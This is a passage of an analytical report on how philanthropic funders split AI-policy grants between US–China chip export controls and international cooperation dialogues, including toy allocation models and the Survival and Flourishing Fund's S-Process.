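- **20 November.** Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

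The September agreement is the better documented of the two. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council, both promising another exchange in or by November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The November understanding is much vaguer. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

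The US Treasury was involved in both the restrictions and the talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent had been promoting the AI dialogue less than a week before. This overlap could help if it lets officials trade one issue against the other, but it could also let a dispute over chips spread easily to talks about safety.

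The quarrel didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In November 2024, after two years of American restrictions on advanced chips, Joe Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These cases count against the strong claim that new controls make agreement impossible.

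The two meetings between leaders don't show that controls are harmless. China had other reasons to keep the Shenzhen meeting, since it was hosting a large regional summit and had a trade truce with the United States to protect. Without the new rule, Xi might have offered more on AI, or less if the restrictions made him keener to bargain, and two meetings aren't enough to tell which.

The limits of the November understanding may owe more to what Trump wanted than to Chinese anger about chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same difference between the two leaders on the day of the Shenzhen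 meeting. If that was the obstacle, the desire to stay ahead would have limited cooperation even without the chip rule.

We also can't tell from these events whether philanthropic grants changed anything. Officials wrote the rule, and Morrison Foerster describes a background of concern about smuggled chips and expected scrutiny from Congress. Some of those officials may have read work by CNAS or CSET, and some of the diplomats may have heard ideas that began in a track 2 dialogue.

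Meetings of experts may be a better test than meetings of presidents. Matt Sheehan, whose research at Carnegie has had support from Coefficient Giving, said in October that the November talks would be worthwhile if they became a structured, continuing dialogue and gave the two sides a way to communicate about AI incidents. It is unclear whether officials held the separate November session they had promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so China still has time to take the countermeasures it has threatened.

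## Is the mix a deliberate hedge?

A funder that can't tell whether chip controls will help or spoil the next round of talks might sensibly fund work on both. This is a hedge in the strict sense only if the funder chooses the mix deliberately and adjusts it as its beliefs about the future change. A foundation would be hedging if it gave more to dialogues after the September 2026 agreement because it now thought a US–China deal was more likely. It would not be if it funded a dialogue because a good proposal happened to arrive, even if its list of grants looked the same.

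No funder in this group appears to have said publicly that it hedges between competition and cooperation. Several have said things that come close.

### What funders say about hedging

Coefficient Giving explicitly describes some of its AI work as a hedge, but over when powerful AI will arrive rather than whether rival states will compete or bargain. In 2025 it set up a team to plan for transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arriving within the next few years. It says its other AI teams, which are organised by subject, "hedge across different possible timelines". AI timelines and the prospects for bargaining might be connected, since treaties take years to negotiate, but Coefficient Giving doesn't connect them in its update.

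Its new head of public policy, Watney, has gone a little further. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he separates disagreements about values, which he leaves to democratic politics, from disagreements about which AI future is coming. For the second kind, he writes, "we can hedge across different worlds". He would hedge by building institutions that can change course as they learn. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. He sees essentially no downside to funding it properly, at about $84 million a year, whatever happens with AI.

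That is more a robust choice than a hedge, because it is a single institution that is useful in every future rather than two things that are each useful in one. Watney also wants faster research on AI verification, and he gives a months-long loophole in chip export controls as an example of government incompetence. He seems to want a government that is good at both verification and export controls. He does suggest paying two or three organisations to pursue one mission with different theories of how to succeed, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA does with rival technologies. But he joined in 2026, so his essay can't explain grants the organisation made between 2019 and 2025.

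In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen give the most direct evidence that the leadership values both sides. They call it "very important" for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, and they also value research into international institutions and ways for countries to coordinate. They say they test different theories of change and adapt their strategy as they learn, which resembles the second condition for a hedge.

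However, they don't present an American lead and international coordination as strategies for different futures. Someone can want both in the same future, as Karnofsky did in 2025 when he argued that a country with a large lead is better placed to propose a deal. Berger and Oehlsen also support experts who disagree with one another, so that the best ideas win out over time. Supporting both sides in the hope of discovering which is right differs from hedging, which means preparing for the possibility of not finding out in time.

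Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* calls technology competition between great powers a root driver of catastrophic risk, because it pushes governments to race for military superiority, distrust their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies. Founders Pledge says its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund looks for projects that "catalyze global cooperation on extreme risks". The fund would be hedging only if it thought competition was the better policy in some futures, and it gives no sign of that. Longview Philanthropy, in its request for chip mechanisms, also didn't say it was unsure whether export controls or a treaty would matter more. Funding a tool that serves both is again closer to a robust choice than to a hedge.

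### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy has long had a policy of spreading its money across worldviews, which is easy to mistake for a deliberate hedge between national-security and international-cooperation work. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Its clearest example was farm animals. By Karnofsky's rough figures, a charity that distributes malaria nets could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could buy the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for one cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't matter. Karnofsky proposed to put significant money behind each worldview he found highly plausible.

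He wanted the organisation to be risk neutral rather than play safe, which means caring only about how much good it does on average and not spending extra to avoid failure. His argument relied on deep uncertainty combined with diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, beyond some point, ten times as much money achieves only about twice as much.

Diminishing returns can favour spreading money even if one option is clearly the best. Suppose a funder divides its budget into ten equal shares and is choosing among ten worldviews. The first share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving all ten shares to the best worldview achieves about 10 units, while giving one share to each achieves 14.

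Coefficient Giving still has the policy. Its *Worldview Diversification* page lists four worldviews, which concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The organisation uses them to divide large sums among causes. Grants to CNAS and the Safe AI Forum both belong under catastrophic risks, so the policy helps explain why Coefficient Giving has both an AI budget and a malaria budget, but not how it divides the AI budget. The same page says that philanthropists should aim for the greatest expected impact, "not simply hedge our bets".

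Karnofsky's original definition is loose enough to cover his own frames of "caution" and "competition", so someone at the organisation could have applied the policy within AI. But the main philosophical argument for the policy would not carry over well to AI. Coefficient Giving thinks some moral views have no common scale, so no amount of evidence could settle how to weigh a hen against a child. But a supporter of chip controls and an organiser of dialogues usually both want to prevent war and catastrophe, and they disagree largely about facts, such as how Beijing will respond.

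Karnofsky also argued from fairness. People with different values, not knowing which of them would become rich, might agree that the rich one should spend something on everybody's priorities. He added that such an agreement might direct more money to neglected areas. In AI policy, this would favour the dialogues, which have far less money than institutions such as RAND, but actual spending favours those institutions.

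*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* objects that the policy only roughly approximates doing the most good, and recommends estimating the value of projects in different areas and moving money until the last dollar does equal good in each. A funder that followed this rule might well end up with a mixed portfolio without intending to hedge.

### Hits-based giving

The organisation's other well-known principle makes a hedge less likely. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Coefficient Giving regards them as equally promising. In the original 2016 version, Open Philanthropy was willing to consider work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefits were large enough.

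A hedge makes results steadier, but a funder that is indifferent between those two grants shouldn't give up any expected benefit for steadiness. Investors hedge partly because a big loss could ruin them. Karnofsky pointed out that a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers nothing like bankruptcy.

Coefficient Giving asks its staff to consider how much damage a badly misguided project could do, and it wants the worst case to be acceptable. This seriously restricts AI policy funding, because people often can't tell which projects are misguided.

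### Sign uncertainty

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, explained the difficulty in 2020. He asked whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. In cases like these, even a project that achieved its goal might do harm.

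He showed the cost of this sign uncertainty with two hypothetical grants of $1 million:

| | Grant that can only help or fail | Grant that might also do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of +100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of −100 units | 0% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost per unit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The second grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, and its expected benefit is positive. But that benefit is half as large per dollar, and the organisation only funds work that clears a minimum return. If that minimum were one unit per $40,000, a grant like this could have at most a 15% risk of the harmful outcome. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty often lowers the value of a goal enough for Open Philanthropy not to prioritise it. He had seen this problem more often in AI governance than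 in some other areas, such as grants for technical research on AI alignment.

Funding both sides doesn't solve this problem. Two grants like the second one, one for tighter chip controls and one for a dialogue, would together cost $2 million and have an expected benefit of 40 units. Each unit would still cost $50,000, even if the dialogue tends to succeed exactly when the controls backfire. The pair would give a steadier result than either grant alone, but it would still fall below the minimum.

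Muehlhauser responded by looking for work that was less likely to push in the wrong direction. He listed research into which goals would be beneficial, work on a few goals the organisation already believed in, training for talented people, and better advice for governments and companies. He counted CSET, which received the funder's largest security grant, as advice, so the stated reason for that grant was to improve advice, not to back competition or to hedge.

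Other work has tried to reduce the uncertainty directly. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 knowledgeable people how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. Funders who are unsure have a similar reason to support RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which studies the race to build AI with general human-level abilities. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) acknowledges gifts made or recommended by Founders Pledge, Tallinn, Longview, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. So all the funders with mixed or probably mixed portfolios have helped to pay for research on the race.

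Research and advice can do harm too. A centre funded to provide neutral expertise may persuade officials that they are in a race, or train people who later write badly designed controls. Muehlhauser accepted that even with the work he thought most helpful, there was usually some doubt about whether it would do more good than harm.

### A small model of splitting the money

A simple model can show when it makes sense to fund both kinds of work. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what any funder believes.

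A hypothetical funder has $10 million and spends *s* million on security and *c* million on cooperation. It thinks there is a 60% chance that only security work will matter and a 40% chance that only cooperation work will.

Suppose first that returns are constant, so that each extra million does as much good as the last:

expected benefit = 0.6*s* + 0.4*c*

The funder does best by spending everything on security, which gives 6 units of benefit, compared with 5 for an even split. Uncertainty alone is no reason to split the money if the aim is to do the most good on average.

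Now suppose that returns diminish with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good:

expected benefit = 0.6√*s* + 0.4√*c*

The best split is where the last dollar does equal good on each side. Security then gets (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 2.25 times as much as cooperation, or about $6.9 million to $3.1 million. The expected benefit is 2.28 units, compared with 1.90 from funding security alone.

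This funder splits its money even though it is not averse to risk. A more cautious funder, which mainly wanted to do tolerably well in either future, would give each side $5 million and be sure of 2.24 units of benefit. Giving security $6.9 million instead yields 2.63 units if security matters and 1.75 if cooperation does. In this example, the cautious funder gives up only about 2% of the expected benefit for that certainty.

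So far neither side gets in the other's way. Let *h* measure how much harm they do each other. If security turns out to matter, the funder gains √*s* but loses *h*√*c*, perhaps because a dialogue revealed something that should have stayed secret. If cooperation matters, it gains √*c* but loses *h*√*s*, perhaps because chip controls soured the talks. Then:

expected benefit = (0.6 − 0.4*h*)√*s* + (0.4 − 0.6*h*)√*c*

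| Harm, *h* | Best security budget | Best cooperation budget | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.9M | $3.1M | 2.28 |
| 0.25 | $8.0M | $2.0M | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | $9.4M | $0.6M | 1.30 |
| 0.67 | $10M | $0 | 1.05 |

At *h* = 2/3, the 60% chance that cooperation work does harm cancels out the 40% chance that it helps. Above that level, any money for cooperation lowers the expected benefit. Above 1.5, security work also does more harm than good, and the funder should support neither. This is another form of Muehlhauser's calculation, because interference gives each grant a chance of a negative result.

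Keeping the original split can do worse than funding security alone, even when cooperation still deserves some money. If *h* is 0.5, spending $6.9 million on security and $3.1 million on cooperation yields 1.23 units, compared with 1.26 from spending everything on security. The level of harm at which a funder should stop splitting also depends on its confidence. With even odds, some splitting makes sense until *h* reaches 1, but a funder that is 90% sure security matters most should stop splitting when *h* reaches about 0.11.

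The two kinds of work might instead help each other, which would make *h* negative. If *h* were −0.25, the best split would be $6.2 million and $3.8 million. The events of 2026 don't show whether *h* is above or below zero.

### What the spending ratio would imply

One can use the model to infer a funder's belief from its spending. Without interference, the main ratio of 38 to 1 would suit a funder about 86% confident that security work would turn out to matter. If all the mixed grants count as cooperation, the ratio falls to 9 to 1, which would imply about 75% confidence.

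These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If *h* is 0.5, a funder only 62% confident in security would also choose a 38-to-1 split. If returns diminish as steeply as Karnofsky guessed, so that ten times the money does twice the good, the same split would imply 93% confidence.

Even a funder with no preference for security could end up with this ratio if there were too little cooperation work to fund. If dialogue organisers could use only about $260,000 out of every $10 million, a funder that was fairly sure cooperation would matter most might still spend the rest on security. The model also assumes that each dollar supports either security or cooperation, but CSET's researchers can produce work that helps with either.

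The calculation also requires the last dollar to be equally useful everywhere, and Coefficient Giving doesn't think its main donor, Good Ventures, has achieved that. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Some of these opportunities exist because Good Ventures chooses not to fund certain groups, and some because grantees want to avoid depending on one donor. A low figure for either side could reflect these limits on Good Ventures' funding.

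### How well the hedge explanation fits

The best case for a hedge is that the cooperation grants take little away from security work while keeping another option open. In the model without interference, a funder that splits its money 38 to 1 between security and cooperation gives up only about 1% of what it could achieve if security matters, and gets 16% of what it could achieve if cooperation matters. Supporting a few dialogue organisers now might also let the funder expand quickly if governments became more willing to bargain. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about AI safety organisations in general, which need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Karnofsky likewise listed the ability to change direction among the benefits of working on several causes.

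Hedging is a sensible strategy, but there is little sign that any funder made these grants as a hedge. For example, Good Ventures doesn't say in its brief descriptions of its grants to the Safe AI Forum that it made them in case relations with China improve.

There is also little evidence that funders adjust the balance. Coefficient Giving's larger renewal for CNAS and smaller one for Sheehan's project fit a hedger that had come to expect more competition, but the funder hasn't linked them to any forecast. None of Founders Pledge's AI grants in the first half of 2026 went to dialogues between rivals, even though Trump and Xi agreed in May to new official talks. It explained its choices by the needs of regulators, who lacked the means to use the powers over AI models that they were about to gain.

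Funders might hedge without saying so. A think tank campaigning for chip controls may not like its donor also paying for talks in case the controls are a mistake, and Longview keeps much of its portfolio private anyway. Silence from Longview and Tallinn is therefore weak evidence that they aren't hedging. It is stronger evidence in the case of Coefficient Giving, which has written at length about uncertainty, worldviews and timelines, and has used the word "hedge" in public. Its leaders may still have planned to hedge between security and cooperation, but the reason they published for funding CSET was to give governments better advice.

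## Does the mix come from disagreement or decentralised choice?

A funder can pay for both chip controls and dialogues without anyone having decided on the balance between them. This could happen in at least four ways:

- Its staff disagree about China, and each camp gets some of what it wants.
- Officers choose grants separately and don't compare them. They needn't disagree about anything. One may know people at defence think tanks while another knows diplomats.
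- Several donors use the same adviser. One pays for a think tank and another for a dialogue, and both grants appear on the adviser's list.
- The funder gives money to somebody else to allocate.

### Who recommended Coefficient Giving's grants

At least two Open Philanthropy staff members supported funding RAND. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the $10.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in October 2023, and Trevor Levin, a member of his AI governance team, recommended the $6 million gift to RAND the following August.

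If either of them had also recommended a dialogue, that would count against a split between factions. But neither Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* nor Good Ventures' description of the Safe AI Forum grants names an officer. Some older descriptions did, including one reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *World Economic Forum* that names Daniel Dewey as the investigator of a $50,000 grant for an AI policy workshop.

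The way Open Philanthropy organised the work is weaker evidence against factions. It filed the grants to RAND, the Simon Institute and the Safe AI Forum under the same focus area, potential risks from advanced AI, and Muehlhauser led the governance part. The dates also don't suggest that one camp took over from another. Open Philanthropy funded Carnegie's research on international governance four months before its first large grant to CNAS, and it funded CIGI a month before one of its gifts to RAND. Officers could still have specialised, with one handling most of the think tanks and another most of the international groups.

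Coefficient Giving says in its request for AI governance proposals that its staff disagree with each other "on many points" and that applicants needn't share the staff's views. It doesn't specify those points, which could as easily concern AI timelines or company regulation as China.

No current or former staff member appears to have publicly attacked the grants on either side. Muehlhauser disagreed openly with a colleague in 2026, but about how much work experience a new grantmaker needs. Karnofsky moved towards favouring an American lead over several years, and explained the change after he had left. Staff also have good reasons to keep any argument about China private, since a public one could embarrass grantees in Washington and endanger participants in Beijing.

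Strong disagreement wouldn't necessarily produce a mixed portfolio. An officer who thinks a dialogue will do harm can argue that its expected benefit is too low, and a colleague can say the same about a think tank. If both arguments succeed, neither project gets funded. The funder will support both only if officers have considerable freedom to ignore each other's objections or don't object very strongly. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish its internal objections or a list of the proposals it has declined, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

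### Several donors and one adviser

More than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures have asked to hear about AI grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, and the number is growing. Applicants can let Coefficient Giving share their proposals with these donors. One donor could fund work on export controls and refuse to fund talks with China, while another could do the opposite.

This can't explain the whole mix, because Good Ventures lists grants to both CNAS and the Safe AI Forum. It better explains some payments by Founders Pledge, whose American charity gave money to RAND and the Safe AI Forum in 2024, probably on behalf of other donors. The charity also passes on money that people outside Founders Pledge have allocated. When Tallinn supported the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in 2024 and 2025, Founders Pledge's charity was the official recipient. A tax return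 listing the charity's payment to the think tank would therefore not be evidence of what Founders Pledge's own staff wanted.

Longview also advises many donors, but it keeps most of their grants private, so there is no way to check whether the same people pay for its work on export controls and on diplomacy.

### Gifts for the recipient to allocate

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend four gifts totalling $24.5 million, about a sixth of the money that Coefficient Giving is known to have given to security institutions. He used one of these gifts to fund RAND's centre on China, so the centre is not evidence of Open Philanthropy's position.

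But Open Philanthropy chose Matheny and had worked with him since he founded CSET. It could predict fairly well that he would spend the money on technology and national security, but less well which projects he would fund.

General support is a milder form of decentralised choice, and groups on both sides have received it. The Simon Institute's grant was for general support, as were two of CSET's. Coefficient Giving holds applications for general support to a higher standard than project applications and expects an organisation's plans to resemble its past successes, which limits how much a recipient is likely to surprise it.

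### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the clearest case of decentralised choice. Tallinn doesn't ask a committee to agree on a list. He uses what the fund calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", which turns several people's separate judgements into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes most of the steps:

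1. An applicant first seeks a "speculation grant", a quicker award that an individual grantmaker can approve. According to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications considered in past rounds had received one.
2. The fund recruits temporary "recommenders" to study the applications. In 2025 there were twelve: six in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with unequal power and benefits. All of them could evaluate any eligible applicant.
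3. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The first $100,000 might pay for essential staff, and the fifth for something merely useful. Economists call this a marginal utility function.
4. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values giving each of them another dollar to direct.
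6. An algorithm simulates the recommenders spending these budgets. In a 2021 version, they took turns to give $1,000 to whichever applicant they thought would use it best.
7. A simulated extra recommender, whose curves are the average of everyone else's, directs some of the money too.
8. The funder looks at the results and can change the final amounts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the system generally favours what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so its results don't represent the group's average opinion.

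Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering three applicants: a think tank that promotes chip controls, a US–China dialogue and a group that tests AI models. Ana thinks the dialogue is worthless, and Ben thinks the think tank is. Both see some value in testing. The numbers are the units of good each recommender expects from each successive $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
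|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 0 |
| Dialogue | 0 | 9, 7, 5, 3 |
| Testing group | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |

The funder has $600,000 and trusts Ana and Ben equally, so each directs $300,000. Ana's first three choices, worth 10, 8 and 6, all go to the think tank, and Ben's, worth 9, 7 and 5, all go to the dialogue.

| Applicant | If Ana directed everything | If Ben directed everything | If each directs half |
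|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | $400,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Dialogue | $0 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Testing group | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

The result is an even split between security and cooperation that neither Ana nor Ben wanted. The testing group, the only applicant they both valued, gets nothing. (If the simulated average recommender directed all $600,000, the testing group would get $100,000.) If Ana thought the dialogue would do harm, she couldn't veto it. She would have to persuade Ben to change his curve, or persuade the funder to let him direct less money.

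The funder can also shift the balance without having any opinion about China. If he let Ana direct $400,000 and Ben $200,000, the think tank would still get $300,000, but the dialogue would fall to $200,000 and the testing group would get $100,000.

### What happened in the 2024 and 2025 rounds

The published results show which track directed money to each recipient, though not which person:

| Recipient | Year | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
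|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | 2024 | $545,000 | $0 | $0 | $36,000 |
| Simon Institute | 2024 | $344,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Simon Institute | 2025 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 2025 | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | $0 |
| IAPS | 2025 | $34,000 | $538,000 | $0 | $0 |

This looks quite like the example. The Freedom Track directed nearly three-quarters of RAND's money and none of the two cooperation groups' money. But the Main Track supported both RAND and the Simon Institute in 2025, so at least one set of recommenders backed both kinds of work. The Main Track's six members may have disagreed among themselves.

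A zero in the table also may not mean opposition. Once the Main Track had given the Simon Institute $400,000, a Freedom Track recommender who liked it might have thought the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Or the recommender might never have looked at the proposal, since the fund required opinions on only about 50 of roughly 120. Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can ask the fund to mark it as controversial, but the fund marked none of the recipients in the table that way.

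The amount each track directed changed a great deal. The Freedom Track directed $3.3 million in 2024 and $14.0 million in 2025, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million that year. Because the funder's curves determine how much each recommender controls, Tallinn's trust in a few people probably helped RAND more than any decision to favour security work.

The balance also depends on the size of the budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates the effect of donors adding $15 million. RAND would get another $360,000. The Simon Institute isn't on the list, but the list leaves out small increases.

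Including these two rounds, Tallinn's known support comes to about $4.2 million for cooperation and $1.1 million for security. The security figure rises to $1.5 million if his 2024 grant to IST was for AI. The 2025 round helps explain why RAND listed him as a donor.

Some of the mix may come from mistakes. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes a colleague whose curves originally capped the amount any applicant could use well at $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the critic disagreed. Another recommender, who thought he might be that colleague, replied that the figure made more sense in context. If a recommender sets such limits too low, the algorithm will spread the money over more applicants than the recommender wants to support.

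The same critic thought the process was good at keeping power with the funders, which matters for how much of the mix was unplanned. Tallinn sees the simulated results before he settles the grants. In 2021 he also selected recommenders partly for their variety of perspectives, with some randomness in the final choice. He has set up a process that lets people with different views fund different things, and he accepts the resulting balance between security and cooperation, though he may not choose it himself.

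Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the process, because the fund publishes the totals for each track but not the curves that Tallinn drew for individual recommenders, and three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous. Recommenders may publish their own curves, which would show whether one person valued both RAND and the Simon Institute.

### Grants that funders initiate

When a funder waits for applications, its portfolio depends partly on who applies. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals set no minimum or maximum number of grants. It offered to support anything promising enough to meet its general standard, so more strong applications from diplomats could have changed the mix without any change in the funder's policy.

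Tallinn's spending on verification hardware was more deliberate. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided to hold a separate round for FlexHEGs, with its own recommenders, and to consider only proposals on that subject. It offered to pay extra for faster results. Companies and universities still had to apply, but their applications could only determine how the verification work was done, and they didn't compete with think tanks for the money. This round supplied about two-thirds of Tallinn's known cooperation funding, so that part of his portfolio can't be an accident of the S-Process. The fund has also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without applications, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

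Coefficient Giving moved in this direction in 2026, and closed its request for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. The staff decide what is missing, recruit someone to lead a new project, and help that person start it. They want to create dozens of projects this way, including ones to build and promote technology for verifying agreements, increase the number of outside auditors, and produce a scorecard for AI companies.

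If Coefficient Giving starts a verification group, that will be better evidence of what it wants than a grant to a group that happened to apply. The funder's staff would have had to conclude that more of this work was needed and then spend months making it happen. Coefficient Giving says that starting projects takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants.

Individual grantmakers may still have a lot of influence. Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Even the lower figure is over seven times the $4.0 million it is known to have given to cooperation work. One grantmaker who cared about verification could therefore change the balance more than all the documented cooperation grants combined.

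Watney's separate team for American AI policy could make such independent choices more likely. If it takes over funding for the Washington think tanks and the existing team keeps the dialogues and verification projects, future grants could split by team, which the older ones don't appear to do.

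## Have observers overdrawn the contrast?

Critics of these funders have made opposing accusations against the same network of donors and think tanks with ties to effective altruism. In 2023 a socialist magazine accused them of pushing the United States into a cold war with China. About two years later, a conservative campaigner wrote that they wanted China to win the AI race.

### The charge of starting a cold war

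In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis argued that longtermists had been key players in the chip controls that the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022. Longtermists believe that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and many of them worry about AI. Among other things, the controls stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. Many commentators put the policy down to ordinary protectionists and opponents of China.

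Davis mostly relied on people's jobs and public statements:

- Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, asked Congress in September 2020 for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He held a senior technology post in the White House in 2021 and 2022.
- Saif Khan wrote several CSET papers in favour of chip controls, then joined the National Security Council in April 2021.
- Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, joined CSET in February 2022 and praised the new rules to Congress a year later.
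- A national commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and Matheny sat on, wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics.

In a follow-up, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), Davis wrote that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. His evidence shows that people from CSET wanted controls and had access to the officials who wrote them, but not that they decided what the rules would be. Schmidt is also a doubtful example of a longtermist, since many people want an American lead in chips for other reasons.

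But Davis could be right about the damage even if nobody wanted a cold war. Funders who cared only about safety could still have made relations worse by paying for experts who saw Chinese AI as a danger and who helped design restrictions that Beijing took as an attack.

More recent critics have put more of the blame on technology companies. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) accuses Silicon Valley of using fear of China to escape regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also traces the idea of a race to the industry, and quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The companies and the think tanks may both have spread the idea, but if much of it came from the companies, Washington would probably have heard plenty about a race even without CSET.

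### The charge of helping China win

In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative campaign group, compares effective altruists to hippies who thought destroying American nuclear weapons would lead to peace with the Soviets. He says the movement's donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and policy fellows. He points out that Dustin Moskovitz was one of Joe Biden's biggest donors, and he traces Senator Richard Blumenthal's plan to license AI developers to a movement-funded fellow in the senator's office. He thinks such rules would delay American companies while Huawei and other Chinese firms carried on with state support.

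He quotes nobody who wants China to win. He also doesn't mention export controls. This is a serious omission, because the same network paid for research on how to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, and such controls could badly hurt Huawei.

According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", said in November 2025 that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll can't show that Open Philanthropy caused this difference.

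A better argument behind these attacks is that tighter Western regulation might give the lead to less careful developers. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior person at Open Philanthropy, took this version of Erwin's charge seriously and had already raised it in 2020.

Erwin's complaint about party politics also has some basis. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as lukeprog, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that other donors had millions of dollars for such work and that good projects were harder to find than money. This is evidence of a domestic political preference, but not of wanting China to win.

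The two charges contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because they are about different policies. Davis objects to chip controls, which are meant to slow China, while Erwin objects to licensing and oversight, which might slow American companies. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it could support both policies. The alleged motives don't fit that combination, since a donor who wanted China to win wouldn't pay for research on cutting off its chipmaking tools, and one who cared only about American dominance wouldn't want to license American laboratories.

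### How people inside the field draw the line

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", while Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. Members of Camp A typically think someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would rather their own company or country did it first.

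These camps are defined by individuals' beliefs, and Tegmark thought that willingness to sign a public statement against superintelligence separated them well. This division is much harder to apply to a funder, which can pay members of both camps.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, sorts activities into two plans instead. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go well even if the race continues. A donor could sensibly support both, but the reply argues that extra money is now better spent on Plan 1, even by people who have more hope in Plan 2, because Plan 1 receives much less funding.

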